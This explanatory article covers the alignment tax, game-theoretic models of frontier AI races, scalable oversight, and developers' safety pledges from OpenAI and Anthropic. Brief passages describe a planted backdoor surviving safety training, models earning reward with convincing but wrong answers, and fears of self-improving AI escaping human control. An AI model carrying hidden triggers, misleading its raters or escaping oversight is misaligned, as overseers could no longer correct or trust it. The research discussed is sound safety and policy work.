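# Conditions under which frontier AI developers could accept a large alignment tax

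## What an alignment tax is and why rivals discourage paying it

An alignment tax is the extra burden of building an AI system that does what its developers intend, compared with building an equally capable system that may not. The burden can be money, computing power, staff time, delay, or a model that performs less well. Some writers call it a safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that readers may take the word "tax" to mean a purely financial charge. The idea matters most for frontier developers, the few companies and public bodies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete closely, so a developer that takes a precaution its rivals skip is at a disadvantage.

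According to Wiktionary, the earliest known use of "alignment tax" is in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Wiktionary also notes that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is capable. The tax is the gap between them, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

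*Aligning adds time* (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least eighteen months. This estimate rests largely on analogies to space probes that nobody can repair after launch and to NASA software that came out almost free of bugs at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These analogies make it hard to believe that the tax is zero, but they don't establish how large it is.

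With no alignment tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to release an unaligned one. If the tax is so large that aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, the developer can only choose between an unaligned system and none at all, so alignment is impossible in practice. Between these extremes, competition discourages developers from aligning their systems, because an aligned system is possible but an unaligned one is cheaper, faster or better.

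Christiano saw two ways to respond. One is to pay the tax, which requires companies or governments willing to do so, perhaps because somebody has persuaded them or because an agreement binds their rivals too. The other is to reduce it through research, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing kinds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the talk under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*, observed that much policy work falls under paying the tax, since better coordination helps developers take on the extra technical effort. A lead over rivals or a treaty can make a developer able to accept the tax, but it does little to reduce it.

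### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the cost into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in recovered most of the loss. Leike suggests measuring such a loss by the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match its score from before alignment. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

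A development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment, including researchers, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this tax for InstructGPT came to 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that spending would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so this kind of alignment work takes up a smaller share of development costs as models get more expensive.

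A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. OpenAI needed about nine months to do this for GPT-3. Later the company could reuse data and code, and three months were enough to get a fairly good model.

Which of these hurts most depends on what the rivals are competing for. In a market for AI services it is performance. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch supplier at very little cost. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, found wider adoption. (The products differed in other ways too, as Leike concedes, so the safeguards may not be the reason.)

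In a race to reach some capability first, delay hurts a developer more than higher costs or weaker performance. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, imagines that the first AI system past a certain threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival then loses, even if its system is twice as capable and costs half as much. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, finishing dates hardly matter, and cost and performance decide who wins. Frontier developers face both kinds of competition, because they sell to customers now and also want to reach the next capability first. They can recover some lost time by spending money, for instance by paying more people to rate answers, but spending does little to speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

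A company without rivals would also feel some of this pressure, since every day of delay costs it sales. Rivals increase the pressure, and so does having to decide on precautions in advance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) points out that a developer making that decision sees clearly that a faster rival may get there first and that the precautions may turn out to be unnecessary. The harm they would have prevented becomes vivid only afterwards. Researchers who want developers to use their methods take this into account. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic text to a model's early training data to make it better behaved, recommends fitting safety techniques into existing training pipelines, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly.

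### Why a small tax today may not stay small

Most measurements so far concern performance, and many of them are reassuring. The usual method, used in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), is to test a model's reasoning before and after safety training and call any drop the safety tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that results depend on how researchers train and test the models, and recommends measuring the loss in each case rather than assuming there is one. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recounts an earlier finding that training on human feedback reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but improved models of 13 and 52 billion on certain tests. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) draws on results of this kind to argue that a large tax looks increasingly unlikely.

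*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* takes seriously the sceptical reply that training on human feedback may make highly capable systems so little safer that its low alignment tax is no guide to the tax for methods that would make them safe. The same post compares AI with cars. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them useful. Once cars no longer exploded, further safety measures began to have drawbacks for the driver.

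Canale tries to measure how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. It models effort as proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is size and the exponent α varies by risk. Safety effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1, in which case it takes a growing share of a budget proportional to model size. For small text classifiers under attack, α was 0.60, so a classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much computing for defence. In a pilot on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes and 0.89 for flattery of the user, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is below it. The pilot also found that training quickly removed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, when the trainers knew the trigger, but at four of the five model sizes the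 backdoor survived safety training that did not target it. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the experiments are too small to support one, but the problems that took little effort to fix were the ones where somebody could see what was wrong.

### Scalable oversight

Developers train a chat assistant partly on human judgement. People compare its answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with a high predicted rating. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they judge a long computer program or an argument in a specialty they never studied, they may reward answers that look convincing but contain mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision fails when an AI agent works faster than a person can review, and when its work lies outside the reviewer's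 expertise. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision working in those cases, usually with help from other AI systems.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments without doing the underlying task. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI evaluators do parts of the judging and other evaluators supervise them in turn, with human judgement at the base. *Process supervision* checks each step of the reasoning as well as the final result. All three use more labour or computing than a quick rating does, and the evidence for them is thin. Checking steps has done well in mathematics and programming, where a step is often plainly right or wrong, but much open-ended work has no such steps. The case for debate is still mostly theoretical. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is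 no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

A developer can't avoid this expense just by having a person supervise the AI. *READY or Not* (2026), which treats supervision as a costly resource to budget for, cites studies in which people working with an AI did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. It adds that compulsory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking. Effective oversight may therefore require experts with good tools and plenty of time.

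### An invented example

Suppose a developer's experts use AI assistants to check a share of the answers on which it trains a new model. The figures here are invented. Developing the model costs $1 billion without the checks, and training produces 10 million answers. Each check costs $350, which covers two hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour and $50 of computing for the assistant. The developer employs 2,000 experts, who work 40 hours a week.

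| Share of answers checked | Cost of checking | Addition to the $1 billion | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.5 million | 0.35% | 10 working hours |
| 1% | $35 million | 3.5% | 2.5 weeks |
| 10% | $350 million | 35% | 25 weeks |
| 50% | $1.75 billion | 175% | 125 weeks |

The rows differ only in how much of the method the developer uses. At 1%, the cost is a small part of a large budget, and the checking can probably run alongside other work. At 10%, the developer pays a third more and may finish almost half a year late. Using 10,000 experts would cut the 25 weeks to five at the same total cost, if that many specialists exist and no round of training has to wait for the checks on the previous one. Research could also lower the cost, which is Christiano's second response. If a better assistant cut the expert's part from two hours to twelve minutes, checking 10% of the answers would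 cost $80 million and take two and a half weeks.

A high percentage tax can also add little to the total cost if it applies to a small part of development. In Leike's example, alignment work costs 1% of a new model's development. A 1,000% tax on that work adds ten percentage points, bringing the total to 11%. Leike was considering AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, where they don't compete for customers, and thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be tolerable there. Delay would still matter, because alignment research has to keep up with the capabilities of new models.

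An alignment tax is large, in the sense that matters for competition, if a developer expects that accepting it would lose it customers, investors or its place in the race. No fixed percentage is therefore large for every developer. A twenty-five-week delay could ruin a developer whose nearest rival is a month behind, but matter very little to one with a two-year lead. The developer's expectation depends heavily on what it believes its rivals will do, and researchers have tried to describe that dependence exactly with formal models of AI races. Five conditions might change the expectation: a clear lead over the next developer or country, an accident frightening enough to alter what governments and customers demand, an agreement among companies to slow down together, a pause between states, or a project that governments run themselves.

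## How a rival's threat sets the amount of safety a developer will buy

Formal models of AI races usually assume that a developer must give up speed to gain safety, and researchers use them to work out how much safety the developer would choose with a rival close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest such models, which many later papers extend or dispute.

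### A single race with a known lead

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, roughly how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

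A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with probability *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. It gains by overtaking if

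*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader also loses everything in a disaster, so it wants as much safety as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. It chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by staying behind, because it values the leader's win at half of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of 0.4 and expect a payoff of 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

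| Lead Δ | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Doubling the lead increases safety as much as halving the enmity does. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so the lead is a fraction of the full alignment tax. If complete safety would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader then spends four months on safety, twice its lead, because the rival would have to take much more risk to overtake it and would rather lose than win that way. At an enmity of 1, the rival would take that risk, so the leader can spend only the two months it is ahead.

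Developers can lower enmity without becoming friends. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, to causes that all the developers value as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is smaller if the developers care less about the causes. Bova and colleagues find that such a promise can leave every developer better off on average if they make it before anybody knows who is ahead. However, the winner might be powerful enough to break the promise.

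### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas with μ and enmity both set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
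|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the danger here because they narrow the gap between the top two. When everybody's capability is public, that gap averages μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it is half as large with five teams as with two. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *The AGI race and existential risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

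The result on information is more surprising and more doubtful. Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows it is weak gambles to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. In other models, information tends to reduce risk. For example, a working paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues finds that publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer, except when it is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The results may differ because teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the threat is. Real developers can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down, and respond if it hasn't.

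The model also leaves out much else. No team earns money before the race ends, and all teams feel the same enmity towards one another. Every team also knows exactly how much safety a given delay adds, which no frontier developer knows.

### Races that last many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers earn a little in every round and a large prize at the end. A developer that takes precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves at speed *s* > 1 but runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. (This *s* is unrelated to the safety level above.) Developers copy whichever strategy seems to be earning more.

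When the prize is close and large, the small earnings and costs hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. They do worse than the safe pair if (1 − *p*)*s* < 1, that is, if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize. Safety spreads by imitation only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), a much higher threshold.

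With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Below a 33% risk, both developers do better by skipping precautions. Above 78%, skipping them is so damaging that safety spreads without help. Between the two limits, everybody would prefer that all developers take precautions, but competition favors those who skip them. At a risk of 60%, for instance, two safe developers each earn 0.5 in prize money per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 0.3. A lone unsafe developer earns 0.6, and its safe rival earns nothing.

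With more than two developers, the middle range grows and the range in which safety spreads by itself disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to gamble. But if the prize is very distant, steady earnings matter more than finishing first, so most developers take precautions. Han and colleagues even find cases where developers are too cautious.

"Too cautious" here means only that the developers' own average payoff would be higher if they took more risk. The model leaves out harm to bystanders, which is a serious gap in a model of AI disasters. Han and colleagues name two other omissions: detected recklessness might lengthen the race, and advanced AI might require winning several separate races.

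In many repeated games, players can keep each other cooperating by copying the other's last move. According to Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, this doesn't work when the prize is close, but sanctions can. Careful developers might sanction a reckless one by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If they can bring it to a halt, safe development prevails throughout the middle range, even if they lose as much speed themselves. Sanctions can also suppress risks worth taking, but rewarding careful developers avoids this problem in several of the cases studied. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find much less unsafe development when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

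### When helping a laggard makes everyone less safe

Governments and cloud companies can change a race by making computing power cheaper for some developers. In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The result depends mostly on θ, a number that sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Doubling performance halves the safety that a given effort produces when θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when θ is 2.

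Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, and that θ is 2. A developer that quadruples the computing spent on each doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding disaster. Cheaper computing therefore makes identical developers less safe when θ is above 1 and safer when it is below 1.

One developer may be better than the other at turning computing into performance. When θ is low, subsidising the laggard can then be the better policy, because a subsidy for the leader would push the laggard to neglect safety. When the trade-off is steep, subsidising the laggard lowers safety, since two closely matched developers both put performance first. Subsidising the leader does less harm and may do some good, because it lets the leader spend more on safety. At the steepest trade-offs, the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

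A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete. Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to the developer that worries more about safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them. Their model also assumes that developers choose only once and care about performance only as a way to win. A developer that wants powerful AI soon might spend its subsidy on speed even without a rival.

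### When a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race

One might expect developers to slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this with a model first circulated in December 2025. Two developers can each launch an AI worth *V* to whoever launches first. Launching costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and otherwise both developers suffer damage *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

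- launching first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)*D*

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels, and launching first beats following whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. But launching is worthwhile in itself only if π*V* exceeds *I* + (1 − π)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each developer launches although it expects to lose by doing so.

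With a launch cost of 1, an even chance of safety and damage of 10, a developer prefers launching to following once *V* passes 2, but expects a gain only once *V* passes 12. At a *V* of 8, it expects to lose 2 by launching first and 5 by letting the rival go first. Doubling the damage to 20 raises the upper limit to 22 and leaves the lower one at 2, which widens the range where a developer prefers to launch despite expecting a loss.

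The problem gets worse if each developer thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a developer gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. If an unsafe AI does damage of 10, launching first lowers the expected damage from 5 to 4. That is worth an extra 1 to the developer, enough to cover the launch cost. This bonus grows with the damage, so an accident that makes the developer expect greater damage could lead it to speed up.

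Tan considers two remedies. One is to make only the developer that launches liable, but the developer would have to put up collateral worth twice *D*, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example with damage of 10, the second-placed developer would need about 45% of it. Verifying that a rival is far behind would also help, though it could set off a sprint once both are close to launching.

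The argument depends on comparing launching now with letting a rival launch first. At a value of 8, both developers would do better if neither launched, but the model includes no way for them to arrange that. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. In the Armstrong model, the severity of a disaster has the opposite effect. Enmity in that model measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to disaster, so if disaster comes to look worse, enmity falls and the leader can take more precautions. The models differ because a developer that is behind in the Armstrong model can win only by taking more risk than the leader would have taken, while in Tan's basic model the risk is the same whoever launches.

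*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate regardless of their choices, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome if each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. At intermediate levels, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

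In a simplified case, racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety knowledge makes them grow by 10%. Both firms are better off keeping to the slower pace together when racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. One firm may still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its newest systems for a while and build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see openness about internal capabilities as supporting restraint.

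Firms in this model can gain more safety only by waiting, so the model covers delay but does not cover the cost of oversight. It also counts only the firms' own losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries' self-interest could favour a moratorium on superintelligence. Its "winner's advantage" plays the same role as enmity, and racing improves a country's chances less when the technology is less predictable.

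### How people play the game

Experimental evidence is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the repeated race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, and could see the rival's last move and progress. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did.

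After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied then faced a risk of losing all earnings from the race. The risk depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, from round two | Expected units each if both always play Safe | Expected units each if both always play Unsafe |
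|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 6.8 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even where they would have earned far more if both players had chosen Safe. The rival's threat partly explains this. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe can expect only 5.4 units by always choosing Safe, but 27.2 by always choosing Unsafe too. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, the player can expect 59 units from Safe and 48.6 from Unsafe.

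Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, played Unsafe significantly more often.

The more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled when the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and being behind raised them. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice,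 the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. In the preregistered type of regression, the effects of race position and the rival's last move both narrowly missed significance.

The experiment is decent evidence that people act more recklessly when their rivals do, but only weak evidence that players who are behind take more risks. Every player had a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. The stakes were a few pounds, and an Unsafe choice put nobody else at risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race with frontier language models as the players and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people do.

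### The five conditions in the models' terms

Each condition that might let a developer accept a large alignment tax changes a different part of these models.

| Condition | What changes | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A clear lead | Δ rises | The leader can afford Δ/*e*, up to complete safety |
| A frightening accident | Developers raise their estimate of the risk *p* or the damage *D* | Higher *p* helps if it passes 1 − 1/(3*s*); higher *D* alone does nothing in Tan's model |
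| An agreement among companies | Each expects the others to slow down; sharing profits also lowers *e* | Pacing can replace racing where both are stable, unless companies can hide their progress |
| A pause between states | Both countries' speed falls to zero | Much the same, but high enmity makes cheating more tempting |
| A government project | The number of teams *n* falls, and one project gets most of the computing | Fewer rivals at home, with foreign ones still in the race |

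Improving one condition can also worsen another. A national project might pool a country's talent and increase its lead from 0.2 to 0.3. But if it also convinced a foreign rival that defeat would be nearly as bad as disaster, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. A multinational project that included the rival would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

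## What developers pay for oversight now and what they have promised

The models above treat a developer's safety level as a known number. Nobody outside a frontier developer can measure it, and developers mostly don't disclose the obvious substitute, the share of their computing power and staff that works on safety. They have been more willing to make promises about safety than to publish the resources they devote to it, so much of the evidence on what they will give up for it comes from what happened to those promises.

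### Shares of computing and staff

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew up a sample of what a company might disclose. This hypothetical sample is the most detailed breakdown in circulation.

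| Use of computing power | Share in the sample |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) | 4% |

The missing 2% seems to be customer traffic that the company also uses as training data. In the sample disclosure, capabilities research gets sixteen times as much computing as all other research. The sample is labeled an example and isn't attributed to any company, so it is not an estimate of what OpenAI or anyone else spends. At most it shows what two people who study the industry thought a realistic disclosure could look like.

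A real disclosure would also be hard to interpret. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and much alignment work does both. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the company's progress on alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of Pachocki's examples, training on human feedback, also made the early AI assistants possible. A company with a large alignment team could honestly report 4% of its research as safety work under the strict definition, but could call half of it safety work under a loose one.

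Safety researchers also compete for chips with colleagues who are testing ideas for the next model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that final training runs take only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A frontier company spends heavily on experiments to find out which of many plausible ideas work. When its managers give chips to a safety team, they usually take them from those experiments.

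The clearest public figure on safety staffing is old and comes from one former OpenAI employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company earlier in 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of human-level AI and that about 16 remained.

Other researchers count publications instead. In a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI papers concern safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies' publications with a ranking that safety researchers commonly assume: Anthropic first, then Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then Meta and xAI. But publication counts are a poor measure of spending, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret and few reasons to hide safety results. Safety therefore probably makes up a larger share of a company's publications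 than of its work.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, whose division of the alignment tax into three kinds appears above. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that existing methods depend on human supervision, which would fail for such systems. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale, which would take a lot of computing.

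OpenAI's 20% pledge is the only well-known case of a frontier developer naming a share of its computing power in advance, and it was smaller than it sounded. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the amount was fixed. If a company's computing power triples every year (an invented rate), an amount equal to 20% of it today is under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The pledge also didn't specify how much the team would get in any given year.

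OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting a fifth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI published no accounts that would show whether it kept the pledge. An auditor of the kind Larsen and Dean propose could have determined this if the pledge had also set a yearly amount.

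### Safeguards that depend on a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards they require. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote in an April 2025 revision, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

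OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own system prevent less harm. This is clearly true for some kinds of misuse, because a would-be attacker refused by one model can switch to another.

If several developers reason the same way, each can relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful, and it is easy to be "stronger than" a rival with almost no safeguards. Each can also truthfully judge that its own adjustment adds little to the existing danger, although the adjustments together may add a lot. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes loosened commitments in general as a "vicious cycle", because they speed up AI development, which is then a reason to loosen them again. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the best part of the clause, since it would at least let outsiders see the cycle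 begin.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. Apart from some escape clauses for extreme cases, the promise didn't depend on what anyone else did.

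Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

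According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The leader in the Armstrong model reasons in much the same way, and the argument is serious if rivals are close behind and less careful. But the original promise was valuable only in that situation, because a company with no close rivals could pause whenever it liked and would hardly need to commit beforehand. Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the promise, that keeping it might put the company at a disadvantage, is also the reason the promise was informative.

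Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy was inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots. Khlaaf sees the change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety".

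The policy's history gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry about other companies. GovAI notes that frameworks of this type became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company's voluntary promise can therefore influence what its rivals must do later, and the argument that a unilateral commitment achieves nothing omits this effect.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a promise similar to one Anthropic had given up. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His essay gives no threshold for "as needed". He also explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, because the company sees no other way to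 stay at the frontier. He would like outside auditors or governments to turn voluntary frameworks into mandatory standards, and Anthropic's executives had reached much the same conclusion about regulation.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

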